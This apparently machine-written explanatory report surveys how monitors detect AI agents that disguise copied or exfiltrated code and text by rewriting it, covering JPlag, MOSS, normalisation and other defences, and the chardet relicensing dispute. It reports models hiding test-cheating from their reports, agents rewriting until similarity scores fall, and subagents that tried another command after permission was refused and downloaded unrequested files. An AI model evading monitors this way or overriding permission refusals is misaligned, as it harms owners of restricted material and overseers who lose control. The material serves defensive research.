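# Detecting AI agents that disguise copied or exfiltrated material by rewriting it

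## What disguised copying is and what a monitor can see

Disguised copying is rewriting restricted material, either source code or prose, in a way that makes its origin hard to recognise, whether or not the writer meant to hide it. Restricted material is code or text that an AI agent may read or hold but may not copy, publish or send to a given recipient. Moving it to a person or place not entitled to it is exfiltration. An agent is a language model that uses tools such as files, a web browser and a command line to carry out a task over many steps. Agents have made disguised copying easy because they can read a file and rewrite it in minutes. A monitor is any person or program that examines an agent's outputs, actions or internal activity for violations. A monitor that searches for copied strings will find none in a thorough rewrite.

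*A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case, a licensing dispute over the Python library chardet, which its maintainer had rewritten with a coding agent. Another case involves the leaked source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In benchmark cheating, *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents trained models on test questions that the rules barred them from using.

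### One function and one paragraph

Suppose a bank's billing system contains the following function, and an agent at work there may read it but may not pass it on.

```python
def late_fee(days, balance, prior_defaults):
    fee = 0
    if days > 10:
        fee = balance * 0.02
    if days > 30:
        fee = balance * 0.05
    if prior_defaults > 2:
        fee = fee * 1.5
    if fee > 400:
        fee = 400
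    fee = round(fee, 2)
    return fee
```

A plain copy reproduces these twelve lines exactly. A light edit changes the names and leaves everything else in place:

```python
def penalty(d, amount, strikes):
    p = 0
    if d > 10:
        p = amount * 0.02
    if d > 30:
        p = amount * 0.05
    if strikes > 2:
        p = p * 1.5
    if p > 400:
        p = 400
    p = round(p, 2)
    return p
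```

A rewrite keeps the function and replaces the construction:

```python
TIERS = ((30, 5), (10, 2))

def surcharge(account):
    percent = next((r for limit, r in TIERS if account.overdue > limit), 0)
    weight = 3 if account.defaults >= 3 else 2
    return min(400, round(account.owed * percent * weight / 200, 2))
```

This code charges the same fee, apart from rounding, and shares no line with the original function. Both versions contain a few of the same numbers, including 10, 30 and 400. But any program that applied this bank's fee schedule would contain them, even if the programmer had worked from the customer brochure and never seen the function.

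A confidential paragraph can go the same way:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Copied | The Leeds plant will close on 14 March. Staff will hear the news on the morning of the closure. Until then, managers should describe the falling orders as a seasonal dip. |
| Lightly edited | The Leeds plant is to close on 14 March. Staff will hear on the morning of the closure. Until then, managers should call the falling orders a seasonal dip. |
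| Rewritten | Production at the company's Yorkshire factory ends in mid-March. Workers find out that same day, and supervisors have instructions to blame weak demand on the time of year. |

Language models do this readily. In *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026), DeepSeek-V2 was told to rewrite whole datasets while keeping their meaning, and it changed "prisoner at the bar" in a legal text to "defendant on trial". Overlap in word sequences fell below 0.65, on a scale where 1 means identical wording. The rewrites could still share much of their phrasing with the originals, so the invented paragraph above may be a harder case than the average item in those datasets.

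### Resemblance, provenance and AI authorship

People who find a suspicious output tend to confuse three questions: whether it resembles the original, whether it came from the original, and whether an AI wrote it.

Anyone who has two pieces of code or text can measure how similar they are, as plagiarism checkers do. JPlag, a widely used checker for code, turns each program into a stream of syntactic tokens and reports how much of the two streams matches. The new names in `penalty` would not affect its result, but it would find few matches in `surcharge`. Other detectors compare meaning instead of form, usually by turning each text into a list of numbers (an embedding) placed so that similar meanings lie close together. These are more likely to detect the resemblance in the Yorkshire factory example.

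Provenance is where the code or text came from. If the programmer with the brochure happened to write `surcharge` word for word, the result would still be an independent implementation, a program that does the same task as the original and was written without access to it. Comparing the two files cannot distinguish that programmer's work from the agent's. A close match in form is still good evidence of copying, since two people rarely make the same hundred small choices, but a poor match does little to rule out copying. Moumoula and colleagues had agents rewrite open-source projects with the original in the agent's working folder, and most of the ground-up rewrites still scored low on JPlag. To establish provenance, a monitor needs evidence of how the work was produced, such as a log of which files the agent opened. A canary, a unique marker planted in the restricted material so that its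 appearance elsewhere reveals a leak, can also provide this evidence if it survives the rewriting.

Detectors of AI-written text estimate whether an AI wrote a text. They look for statistical habits in the wording and don't compare the text with an original, so they can't show whether it was copied. For example, a clerk can retype the Leeds memo by hand, and an agent can write a lawful late-fee function from the brochure. These detectors don't help a monitor checking an agent's output, because an AI wrote all of it. They become useful when a text has turned up on a public site and nobody knows how it got there. Some developers prepare for that situation with a watermark, a statistical pattern that a detector with the right key can recognise. *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* (2026) extends the idea to the sequence of steps an agent takes. Such a watermark can link a piece of work to an agent,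 but it doesn't show which sources the agent used.

### What the monitor has to work with

How hard disguised copying is to detect depends a great deal on what the monitor can see. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists four things that a monitor of an AI system can observe: its inputs, outputs, chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out on the way to an answer) and internal cognition. For copying, the list must also include the original material.

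A monitor that holds the originals can compare an agent's output with them. This is easy to set up for one secret function, but with two million files the monitor has to search, and every extra file adds another chance of an accidental match. Many monitors hold no originals. A code-hosting website, for example, has no copy of a bank's billing system, so its monitor can only check whether an upload looks like something a bank would keep private. It is also unclear whether a company should give its monitor a copy of every secret, since the monitor would then be one more place the secrets could leak from.

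Outgoing messages are the natural place for a check, because a monitor there can stop the material before it leaves. But the monitor cannot see how the agent obtained its information, or what the agent has collected but not yet sent. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) measures acquisition and disclosure separately across 1,182 test cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 acquired private information in about 21% of them, and in 18.5% of those acquisitions it disclosed nothing. A check on messages alone would have missed these acquisitions.

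A monitor with the full record of the agent's work can trace where material came from instead of only comparing texts. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes in such a record the instructions, search queries, retrieved documents, tool calls and their results, memory operations, messages between agents and final responses. If the record shows the agent opening the billing file at 10:02 and writing `surcharge` at 10:05, it matters much less that the two have no line in common. In the experiments of Moumoula and colleagues, only the session record revealed that the agent had had the original. Access does not prove use, however, because an agent may open a file, find it unhelpful and write its own version. Records also have gaps. In an average of 13% of cases in *PrivacyPeek*, agents disclosed the information when questioned although the test had detected no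 earlier acquisition of it. A monitor can rely on a record only as far as it is protected against later changes, and Wang and colleagues found little reporting on such protection in the systems they surveyed.

The record may include the chain of thought, where an agent sometimes states what it is doing. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that monitors restricted to a model's actions did much worse than monitors that read its reasoning. Those models were small and had an unusual design that passes data through the same layers repeatedly, so the size of the gap may be different for large commercial agents. The stated reasoning can also be misleading. Casper and Mindermann point to models that credited an answer to a logical argument when they had taken it from a hint, and warn that training against a monitor can teach a model to obscure its reasoning.

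The model's internal activity, which underlies its written reasoning, consists of the numbers its network computes as it reads and writes. A monitor could in principle use these numbers to detect that the model is drawing on the billing file while it produces quite different words. However, only someone who runs the model can read them, which rules out most outside parties, and interpreting them is an unsolved research problem.

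### Who wanted the disguise

The `surcharge` function could have come about in several ways. A contractor who wants to sell the bank's code might have told the agent to make it unrecognisable. An engineer might have asked the agent to add late fees to a public project, and the agent found the restricted function, copied its logic and restructured it to fit the new code, without intending to conceal anything. Or the agent might have learned that a filter checks outgoing code, and restructured the function to get it past the filter. The resulting code may be identical in all three cases.

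An agent can easily disguise copied material without anyone intending it. In their experiments, Moumoula and colleagues asked the agent for a new architecture, a common request in software work, and never asked it to hide a copy. *What Survives Self-Evolution* (2026) examines a mixed case. A person obtains another company's leaked agent package, which contains prompts and tool code, and feeds it to a program that repeatedly rewrites it and keeps the versions that score best on that person's own tasks. The person wants to pass the package off as their own, but the program is guided only by the score, and its objective doesn't refer to the hidden marks that the owner added to prove descent.

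An agent's own account is a poor guide to its intentions. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave five models coding tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, so no honest solution could pass every test. Three of the models cheated in most episodes. When they cheated, they recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 95% of episodes but clearly disclosed it in their reports in 27%. Adding one sentence to say that the specification took priority stopped the cheating in all 280 further episodes, which suggests the models were trying to pass the tests more than to deceive anyone. The study did not concern copying, but a monitor that relied on agents to report where their code came from would face the same lack of disclosure.

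The right response depends on the intent behind the copying. If an agent was only trying to finish its task, clearer instructions may fix the problem. The employer or the courts would deal with the contractor. An agent that means to evade its monitor is a problem for AI control, the field that studies how to keep an AI system from causing harm even if it is trying to. A detector's error rates are also less reliable for such an agent, because they come from a sample of past rewrites, and an agent that can guess how the detector works will write something unlike the sample.

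### Counting hits and false alarms

Most detectors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which an item gets a flag. Suppose a monitor screens 10,000 outgoing items, of which 100 are disguised copies, with this result:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real copies | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Innocent items | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

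The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of real copies that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent items that it flags, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real copies, here 80 out of 179, or about 45%. So more than half of the alarms are false, even though the detector flags only 1% of innocent items.

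Precision also depends on how common copying is. If only 10 of the 10,000 items were copies, the same detector would catch 8 of them and raise about 100 false alarms, so precision would drop to around 7%. Exfiltration by agents is presumably rare in most workplaces, so even a small false-positive rate can overwhelm a security team with false alarms.

AUC sums up a detector's performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that the detector scores a random copy above a random innocent item, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC can hide how many copies a detector catches at a low false-positive rate, which is what matters most for monitoring. For example, one detector might rank 80% of copies above every innocent item and scatter the rest at random among the innocent ones. Another might rank every copy above 90% of the innocent items and below the top 10%. Both have an AUC of 0.9,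 but at a false-positive rate of 1%, the first catches about 80% of the copies and the second catches none.

For this reason many researchers fix the false-positive rate in advance and report how many true cases the detector still catches. *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* fixes it at 1%. One version of its detector, which needs exact matches, recognised all the unaltered marked work and about 5% of it after renaming. Another version, which matches by cluster, recognised 78% before renaming and 53% after.

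A detector's false-positive rate also depends on which innocent items it is tested on, and the rate will look better if those items are easy to tell apart from copies. Moumoula and colleagues tested whether the outside software libraries a program imports can show that it was derived from another program. Their agents' rewrites kept 54% of the original's imports, while unrelated projects had about 10% of them. But independent implementations of the same task, which one of the researchers wrote without copying from the originals, also had 54%. When imports were used to distinguish the rewrites from these independent programs, the AUC was 0.45, which is indistinguishable from chance with only six such programs to test on.

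## Matching code after renaming, reordering and refactoring

A monitor that has the original code can measure how much of it appears in an agent's output. Universities developed most of the tools for this to catch students who hand in each other's programs. How well these tools detect copying after changes deeper than renaming depends on what they compare and how long a match must be to count.

### How JPlag compares two programs

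Maisch, Schmid and colleagues (2026), in *Same Same But Different*, use a short Java method as an example. It prints one plus the square root of every whole number below `n`:

```java
void printRoots(int n) {
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        double d = sqrt(i);
        d++;
        println(d);
    }
}
```

They then make two small refactorings, which are changes to a program's structure that leave its behaviour alone. A while loop replaces the for loop, and the step that adds one to `d` moves inside the print call:

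```java
void printRoots(int n) {
    int i = 0;
    while (i < n) {
        double d = sqrt(i);
        println(++d);
        i++;
    }
}
```

*Finding Plagiarisms among a Set of Programs with JPlag* (Prechelt, Malpohl and Philippsen, 2002) describes how JPlag handles such a pair. JPlag first parses each program, working out its grammatical structure as a compiler does. It then goes through that structure in order and records one token for each significant element, such as the start of a loop, a variable declaration, an assignment or a method call ("apply" in the table below). It ignores names, comments, spacing, constants and the operators inside an expression, so it would record the same single token for `fee = balance * 0.02` and `fee = balance * 0.05`.

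| Version | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Original | method start, variable, loop start, variable, assign, variable, apply, assign, apply, loop end, method end |
| Refactored | method start, variable, variable, loop start, variable, apply, apply, assign, assign, loop end, method end |

JPlag then looks for runs of tokens that occur in both lists. Its algorithm, greedy string tiling, finds the longest common run, marks those tokens as used, and searches the remaining tokens for the next longest. It stops when all remaining runs are shorter than a set minimum match length. Without a minimum, almost any two programs would look alike, because very short runs, such as an assignment followed by the end of a loop, are very common. The runs may come in any order, so moving whole methods around the file does little to hide copying.

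The similarity of programs A and B is the share of their tokens that these runs cover:

sim(A, B) = 2 × covered tokens / (|A| + |B|)

Here |A| and |B| are the lengths of the two token lists. The factor of 2 is there because each run covers tokens in both lists.

Both square-root methods have 11 tokens. Maisch and colleagues align the two token lists, find four common runs of two tokens each, and conclude that the similarity is 0% with a minimum match length of 3. But the run "variable, loop start, variable" also occurs in both lists, one place later in the second, and greedy string tiling would find it. This run covers 3 tokens in each list, so the similarity is 6/22, or 27%. With a minimum of 4 or more, including JPlag's default of 9, it is 0%.

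Prechelt and colleagues tried minimum match lengths from 3 to 40. Low values produced chance matches and high values missed altered passages, but a moderately wrong choice made little difference. To test JPlag, they posted 12 student programs online and asked volunteers to disguise them. Most volunteers spent 7 to 40 minutes. With a cutoff of 50% similarity, JPlag caught 92% of the plagiarised pairs for a graphical game of about 260 lines and 73% for a matrix exercise of about 40 lines, in both cases without a false alarm. It did worse on the students' own answers to the matrix exercise, where 7 of the 11 pairs it flagged were not plagiarised. A short, standard routine can be written in only a limited number of ways, so a monitor is likely to raise similar false alarms on a function as small as `late_fee`.

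The volunteers changed names 44 times, layout 48 times and comments 30 times, all without effect, because these changes don't alter the tokens JPlag compares. All 35 changes to control structures, such as turning a for loop into a while loop, and all 28 changes to temporary variables broke the match at that spot. But one broken match hardly lowers the score of a long program, so a copyist has to make such changes every few lines. Fewer than one in ten of the disguises succeeded. Prechelt and colleagues concluded that beating JPlag takes a lot of work. That deters lazy students, but a company gets no such protection from an agent that can restructure every line in minutes.

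Ebrahim and Joy (2026), in *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?*, compared JPlag, a similar tool called Dolos, and five measures that researchers normally use to grade AI-written code. They used 2,282 pairs of Java programs, counting 911 pairs twice, once with template code and once without. They sorted the copies into six levels of disguise. At the first three levels, the copyist changes only the layout, names or declarations. At the fourth, the copyist splits or merges functions or changes their parameters, at the fifth swaps loops and conditions for equivalent ones, and at the sixth rewrites the decision logic. Every method did best at level one and got worse from level four onwards. `surcharge`, the rewritten version of `late_fee`, would be at level six.

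### How MOSS searches a large collection

JPlag compares programs pair by pair, so a monitor that guards two million files would need two million comparisons for each outgoing file. MOSS, a plagiarism checker that went online in 1997, avoids this with an index. *Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003) explains how it works.

MOSS first strips out details that don't matter, such as spaces in text or the names of variables in code. It then takes every overlapping string of k characters, called a k-gram, and converts it to a number with a hash function, which always gives the same number for the same string. An index of all these numbers would be much larger than the documents, so MOSS keeps only some of them, as fingerprints. It chooses them by winnowing, which selects the smallest hash in each window of w consecutive hashes, or the rightmost of the smallest if there is a tie.

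Schleimer and colleagues illustrate this with a line from a song, "A do run run run, a do run run". Without spaces and punctuation, the line both starts and ends with the string `adorunrun`. With k = 5, this string contains five k-grams, whose hashes might be 77, 74, 42, 17 and 98. A window of w = 4 hashes fits over these five in two positions, and the smallest hash in both is 17. MOSS therefore keeps 17 at both the start and end of the line, and the two fingerprints match. It keeps 5 of the line's 17 hashes in total.

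MOSS always finds a match when two documents share a run of at least w + k − 1 characters, which is 8 in this example. A run of that length contains w consecutive k-grams, enough to fill a window. MOSS selects the smallest hash based only on the window's contents, so it selects the same hash in both documents. Shared runs shorter than k characters never match, which keeps out common words and idioms. Runs between these lengths may match.

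Winnowing catches every matching run of a set length while keeping about 2/(w + 1) of the hashes, where w is the window size, or about 2% with a window of 100. An older rule, which kept only the hashes divisible by some number p, would miss about 13.5% of those runs for the same amount of storage. Among 500,000 web pages, Schleimer and colleagues found a stretch of more than 29,900 characters in which the older rule kept no hashes.

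MOSS stores each fingerprint and its location in an index, looks up each document's fingerprints there, and ranks the matching documents by how many fingerprints they share. It can also ignore material that everyone may use. For example, if a lecturer submits the template for an assignment, MOSS discards any match with it. A company could do the same with open-source libraries that appear in both its restricted code and its public code.

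The guarantee applies only to runs that are left unchanged. If a copyist changes something in every stretch of w + k − 1 characters, MOSS may find no match, just as frequent small edits keep matches below JPlag's minimum length. When Prechelt and colleagues ran both tools on the students' answers to the matrix exercise, with a fixed cutoff for each, JPlag found four of the six plagiarised pairs and MOSS found one.

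### Removing dead code and restoring the order

Copyists can automate these edits without AI. A program called Mossad inserts statements that do nothing at random places until the similarity score falls below a chosen value, and checks that the compiled program still does the same thing. Sağlam, Brödel and colleagues (2024) found in *Detecting Automatic Software Plagiarism via Token Sequence Normalization* that adding 50% to 60% more statements brought JPlag's average similarity between copy and original below 25%.

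Their remedy, token sequence normalisation, cleans up both token lists before JPlag compares them. They demonstrate it on a program that prints the squares of the numbers from 1 to 10. The disguised copy has an extra line, `boolean debug = false;`, and increments the loop counter before the print statement instead of after it. The method builds a graph with one node per statement. Arrows show which statements use values from which others, and which must stay in order.

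The method marks a statement as critical if it does something beyond changing variables, such as printing. It then removes dead code, meaning statements whose values never reach a critical statement, which includes the `debug` line. It sorts the remaining statements by their distance from the start of the graph and breaks ties by token type. The counter and the print statement therefore end up in the same order in both versions, and the two token lists are identical.

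Sağlam and colleagues tested this on 1,115 student programs and 285 disguised copies. For copies with inserted statements, similarity to the original rose from 10–30% to at least 95%. The scores of unrelated programs rose by less than 1% on average. Reordering alone did little to hide copying, since those copies averaged at least 90% similarity even without the defence.

Normalisation can't undo refactoring, because refactoring changes statements that the program needs. Every line of the second square-root method contributes to what it prints, so there is no dead code to remove, and sorting doesn't turn a while loop back into a for loop. Normalisation also removes only the dead statements it can identify. If a copyist inserts a call that writes a line to a log file, the call counts as critical and stays.

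### Joining broken matches

Another defence works after the comparison and makes no assumption about what the copyist did. *Mitigating Obfuscation Attacks on Software Plagiarism Detectors via Subsequence Merging*, by Sağlam, Niehues and colleagues, describes subsequence match merging, which relies on the fact that any successful disguise has to break long runs of matching tokens into short ones. The method collects all the common runs, including those below the minimum match length. Two runs are neighbours if one follows the other in both programs with no other run in between. If both neighbours are at least two tokens long and the gap between them averages no more than six tokens, the method joins them and drops the gap from both programs. It repeats this until no more runs can be joined, then discards any run still below the minimum.

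In the square-root example, with a minimum match length of 3, the three runs to join are "variable, loop start, variable", "apply, assign" and "loop end, method end". Merging removes the gaps of one or two tokens between them, which produces a single run of 7 tokens and leaves lists of 8 and 9 tokens. Similarity rises from 27% to 14/17, or 82%. The merged run would still be too short to count under JPlag's default minimum of 9, but real programs have far more tokens to join.

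In tests on five sets of student programs, merging matches raised the median similarity between copy and original by 16 to 39 percentage points for copies with inserted statements, 30 to 44 points for copies with a random quarter of their tokens changed, and 6 to 19 points for copies rewritten by GPT-4. Similarity between unrelated programs also rose, usually by 2 or 3 points but by about 9 in the set with the shortest programs. Allowing larger gaps between merged matches would detect more copies but also join more chance matches between unrelated programs.

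Merging doesn't help when no short runs survive, or when the copyist has shuffled them so thoroughly that few are still next to each other. A related idea is to let JPlag match different tokens that stand for similar constructions, but Maisch, Hagel and Bartel (2025), in *Towards Robust Plagiarism Detection in Programming Education*, found that this widened the gap between copies and originals by only 1 to 6 points.

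In *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI*, Sağlam and Schmid (2025) tested normalisation and merging, separately and together, in more than four million comparisons. The largest gains were 99.65 points against inserted statements, 22 against refactoring and 19 against rewriting by AI. They report differences between medians because they consider fixed thresholds misleading. A threshold set in advance is arbitrary because unrelated answers to one assignment may be much more alike than unrelated answers to another. Researchers who set the threshold afterwards can tune it to favour their own tool.

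The difference between medians is a good way to compare tools, and it suits a lecturer who reads a ranked list from the top. The lecturer also has hundreds of innocent answers to the same assignment, which show what an ordinary score looks like. A monitor that has to release or hold a single file has no such group. It needs a threshold, and the difference between medians doesn't show how many copies it would catch at a false-positive rate of 1%.

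### Rewriting both programs into one form

Maisch and colleagues built a tool called Nocte to undo refactoring as well. It turns each program into a code property graph, which combines the program's grammatical structure with the order in which its parts run and the ways they depend on each other. Nocte searches the graph for patterns that a copyist might have created and replaces each one with a standard form, again and again until nothing changes. Along the way it also removes dead code and sorts the statements. It then produces the tokens, and JPlag compares them as usual. Nocte has 14 of these transformations:

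| Disguise | What Nocte does | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Adding useless elements | Removes empty methods, constructors and classes, methods that only return a stored value, and methods and constructors that only throw an error | 6 |
| Moving constants to another class | Moves a constant back to the only class that uses it | 1 |
| Extracting code into new variables or wrappers | Puts single-use variables and constants back where the program uses them, and unwraps values from Java's `Optional` container | 4 |
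| Swapping equivalent constructions | Reverses if-else statements that have a negated or "not equal" condition, and turns every for loop into a while loop | 3 |

This kind of clean-up gives both square-root methods a while loop with one statement inside, `println(sqrt(i++) + 1)`. Their token lists are then identical, so the similarity is 100%.

The evaluation used 1,037 original student programs in Java, 490 disguised copies, and 50 programs that GPT-4 wrote from the text of an assignment. The first two columns of results below show the gap, in percentage points, between the median similarity of copies to their originals and the median similarity of unrelated programs. The last column gives Cliff's delta, which measures how far a defence raised the scores of GPT-4's copies above those from plain JPlag. It is 0 if the defence made no difference and 1 if every score with the defence was higher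 than every score without it.

| Defence | Inserted statements | Refactoring | Rewriting by GPT-4 (Cliff's delta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token sequence normalisation | 80–99 | No gain over plain JPlag | 0.01–0.05 |
| Subsequence match merging | 8–58 | 23–39 | 0.11–0.20 |
| Nocte | 80–99 | 76–92 | 0.04–0.09 |

Nocte's result for refactoring is close to a best case. The researchers disguised the code with separate software, but they used only kinds of refactoring that Nocte has rules for. A copyist who used other kinds would be harder to detect. The rules are also specific to Java, so other languages would need their own.

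Nocte also made unrelated programs look slightly more alike. On a Tic-Tac-Toe assignment, the increase in similarity had a Cliff's delta of 0.23 for unrelated programs and 0.06 for GPT-4's copies. The comparison is rough, because the scores of unrelated programs lie close together and a small shift changes the order of many of them. Still, it gives little reason to think Nocte would help a monitor pick out those copies.

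The 50 programs that GPT-4 wrote from scratch resembled each other more than the students' programs did, which suggests another source of false alarms. In the tests of match merging, the median similarity under plain JPlag was 21% between GPT-4's programs and 6% between unrelated human ones. If agents write both a company's restricted code and its public code, innocent pairs will probably score higher than they did in the classroom, and a threshold based on student work will be too low.

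### Why the rules fail against free rewriting

GPT-4's copies were easier to catch than the mechanical ones. On one assignment, plain JPlag gave them a median similarity to the original of 61%, compared with 20% for inserted statements and 18% for refactoring, so the defences had less to repair. But in the merging study, Sağlam and colleagues used the same 15 prompts on every assignment, and the median similarity ranged from 17% to 76% across assignments. Some of the rewrites were therefore good disguises, and an agent that can run JPlag, which is open source, could keep rewriting until the similarity is low.

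GPT-4 is also an old model. Maisch and colleagues left out their longest programs, which averaged about 1,500 lines, because they exceeded its input limit, whereas agents now rewrite whole repositories. Vague prompts worked best. GPT-4 changed more of the structure when the researchers asked for code that looked different and behaved the same than when they named specific tricks, such as inserting dead code.

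The rewrites included changes to loops, changes of algorithm, and calls to library functions in place of handwritten code. Nocte's developers could add rules for the loops but consider the other two out of scope. Each rule recognises one pattern and replaces it with an equivalent one, so Nocte can reverse, one by one, the local edits a copyist made to the original. It can't do this if the copyist wrote new code for the same purpose, because there are no edits to reverse.

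Suppose someone adapted Nocte's rules to Python and applied them to the two late-fee functions. In `surcharge`, the variables `percent` and `weight` and the constant `TIERS` are each used once, so the rules would fold them into the last line and leave a single return statement. `late_fee` would keep its four if statements. The rules would tidy both functions but couldn't make them identical, because the functions round differently and Nocte applies only changes that preserve behaviour exactly.

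More rules would help with particular tricks, but no list of rules can bring every pair of equivalent programs to the same form. Such a list could be used to decide whether any two programs do the same thing, which computer scientists have proved no program can do in general. A tool that matched `surcharge` with `late_fee` would presumably also match `late_fee` with the work of a programmer who had only read the bank's brochure. Sağlam and colleagues regard this as an intrinsic limit of plagiarism detection, for human examiners as well as for tools, because after enough reimplementation a copy looks like an unrelated program that behaves similarly.

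### Comparing compiled code

Another approach is to compare software birthmarks instead of source text. A birthmark is a set of features that a copy should inherit from the original and that independently written programs should not share. Unlike a watermark, it does not have to be added in advance. In *Detection of LLM-assisted Code Plagiarism Using k-gram Software Birthmarks*, Fedorov, Monden and colleagues (2026) tested one such birthmark on code that language models had rewritten.

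The researchers took their features from Java bytecode, the low-level instructions that the Java compiler produces. Compiling removes some disguises, because a for loop and the equivalent while loop become much the same jump instructions. A monitor can also use bytecode when it has the finished program but not the source. The researchers kept only the type of each instruction and collected every distinct sequence of k instructions in the program. The set of these sequences is the program's birthmark. For k = 2, the instructions `aload_0`, `getfield`, `ifnull`, `return` give three pairs: `aload_0` with `getfield`, `getfield` with `ifnull`, and `ifnull` with `return`.

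The researchers started with 19,277 source files from popular open-source projects. They kept the 1,812 that compiled on their own, then narrowed these to the 352 that were between about 30 and 1,000 lines long. ChatGPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude-Haiku-4.5 each rewrote all 352 files, with instructions to change the syntax, format and structure but not what the code does. The researchers then compared each rewrite with its original, and each original with an equal number of files from other projects. Their score is the harmonic mean of the share of rewrites that the method recognised and the share of unrelated files that it cleared, so it is high only when both shares are high.

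Short sequences worked best. Averaged over six ways of comparing birthmarks, pairs of instructions scored 0.830, triples 0.822, and longer sequences lower. The choice of comparison mattered more. The Dice index did best, averaging 0.946. It is twice the number of sequences two programs share, divided by the total number in both sets. JPlag uses the same ratio but counts only tokens in long runs, while the Dice index counts very short sequences wherever they occur. Edit distance, which depends on the order of the sequences, scored 0.276. Evidently the models moved a lot of code around but left many small combinations of instructions unchanged.

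These numbers are better than one might expect from the earlier results against GPT-4, but the studies aren't comparable. Fedorov and colleagues didn't run JPlag on their files, and they chose the threshold for each score on the same data they used to calculate it, which makes the scores look better than they would on new files. They also dropped 103 of the 1,056 rewrites because the code didn't compile.

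Even a monitor with a score of 0.946 would raise many false alarms. If it flagged 94.6% of copies and passed 94.6% of other items, and 1% of outgoing items were copies, only about 15% of its alarms would be real.

How recognisable the code remained also depended on which model rewrote it. Rewrites by ChatGPT-5.1-Codex-Mini were the hardest to recognise, with an average score of 0.860, compared with 0.926 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 0.932 for Claude-Haiku-4.5. It also had the fewest compilation failures, 10 against 39 and 54. All three are small, inexpensive models, and a stronger one might leave fewer instruction pairs intact.

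The test's biggest weakness is that its innocent files came from other projects and mostly did other things, which made them easy to tell apart from copies. Fedorov and colleagues included no independent implementations of the same task, the case in which evidence from imported libraries failed for Moumoula and colleagues. The scores therefore don't show whether a birthmark can distinguish a copy of `late_fee` from another programmer's version of the same fee schedule.

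## Agents that rewrite whole repositories

An AI agent rewrote all of chardet, an open-source library that detects which character encoding a text file uses. Developers download the library more than 130 million times a month. In a dispute over it in March 2026, the main question was whether a low JPlag score can show that a program is an independent implementation.

### The chardet dispute

Mark Pilgrim released chardet in 2006 under the LGPL, a copyleft licence that lets anyone change a program and pass it on if the new version carries the same licence. Dan Blanchard, who has maintained chardet since 2012, wanted more permissive terms, partly because the LGPL had kept chardet out of Python's standard library. In early March he released version 7.0.0 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Anthropic's Claude had written the code in five days from his design.

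Willison (2026) quotes both sides of the licence dispute in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a "clean room" implementation*. Pilgrim objected that the maintainers had no right to change the licence. He considered it irrelevant that version 7 was a complete rewrite, because they had "ample exposure to the originally licensed code". Blanchard admitted the exposure but argued that only the result mattered. He had started Claude in an empty repository, told it not to base anything on LGPL code, and compared the versions with JPlag. The maximum similarity between version 7 and the previous release was 1.29%, while older releases had mostly scored 80% or more.

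JPlag's maximum similarity compares the number of matching tokens with the length of the shorter program. Blanchard, in *chardet rewrite controversy*, later also gave the average similarity, which accounts for the length of both programs. It was 0.04%, but this means very little because version 6 had about 293,000 lines, most of them machine-generated, and version 7 had about 4,000. Even if Claude had copied every line of version 7 from version 6, the average would have been only about 3%. The maximum is the fairer measure. It reflects three matches totaling 47 tokens, such as two blocks of import statements, and none of them looks like copying.

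Blanchard also published the transcripts of the rewrite, which show that Claude did not stay within its empty repository. On the first day, a subagent, a helper that Claude starts for part of a task, tried to search the old source code on his computer. When he refused permission, it tried another command, and the attempts stopped only after he moved the new project elsewhere on the disk. Two days later, subagents downloaded old source files that he had not asked for, including one of 567 lines, although the code that detects encodings was finished by then. Blanchard himself had also directed Claude to several old files, most of which he had written. Claude had also learned about chardet in training, and it described the library's design in detail, with some mistakes, without access to the source code.

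Richard Fontana, who helped write version 3 of the LGPL, saw no basis for concluding that the licence still applied, because nobody had identified copyrightable material from the old code in the new code. Meeker, in *The Chardet Controversy*, thought this analysis was probably right. Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, objected to the similarity score because a translation of chardet into Lisp would also score very low, yet most people would still say it derived from the original. No court has ruled on the case. Bradley Kuhn is leading an analysis of it at the Software Freedom Conservancy and has advised commercial users to call a lawyer in the meantime.

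### Clean rooms and the Altai test

Long before AI, companies used clean-room engineering to rewrite a program and prove that the new code was independent. One team studies the program and writes a specification of what it does. A second team, which has never seen the source code, writes a new program from the specification alone. Compaq used this method in 1982 to clone the BIOS, the built-in start-up software of IBM's personal computer. The law firm Reed Smith explains that the process should also produce records that a company can later show to a court. Because the proof rests on the separation between the teams, it would hold even if the two programs looked alike.

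*Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.* (1992) is an important US case on such rewrites. A programmer, Arney, left Computer Associates for its competitor Altai and took source code with him. About 30% of the program he wrote at Altai came from that code. When Computer Associates sued, Altai locked the stolen code away, kept Arney out of the project, and had eight other programmers rewrite the program over six months from a description of the services it had to provide. Altai owed $364,444 for the first version, but Computer Associates claimed that the rewrite was also a copy because it kept the original's structure.

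The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard the case, set out a three-step test. A court first breaks the original into levels, from individual instructions up to the program's overall purpose. At each level, it filters out whatever efficiency or outside requirements dictated and anything in the public domain. Finally, it compares what is left with the suspected copy. If a court applied this test to `late_fee`, the bank's fee function, it would probably filter out the rates, the day limits and the 400 cap, because the fee schedule dictates them. A plain chain of if statements is also an obvious way to write such rules, so little would be left to compare.

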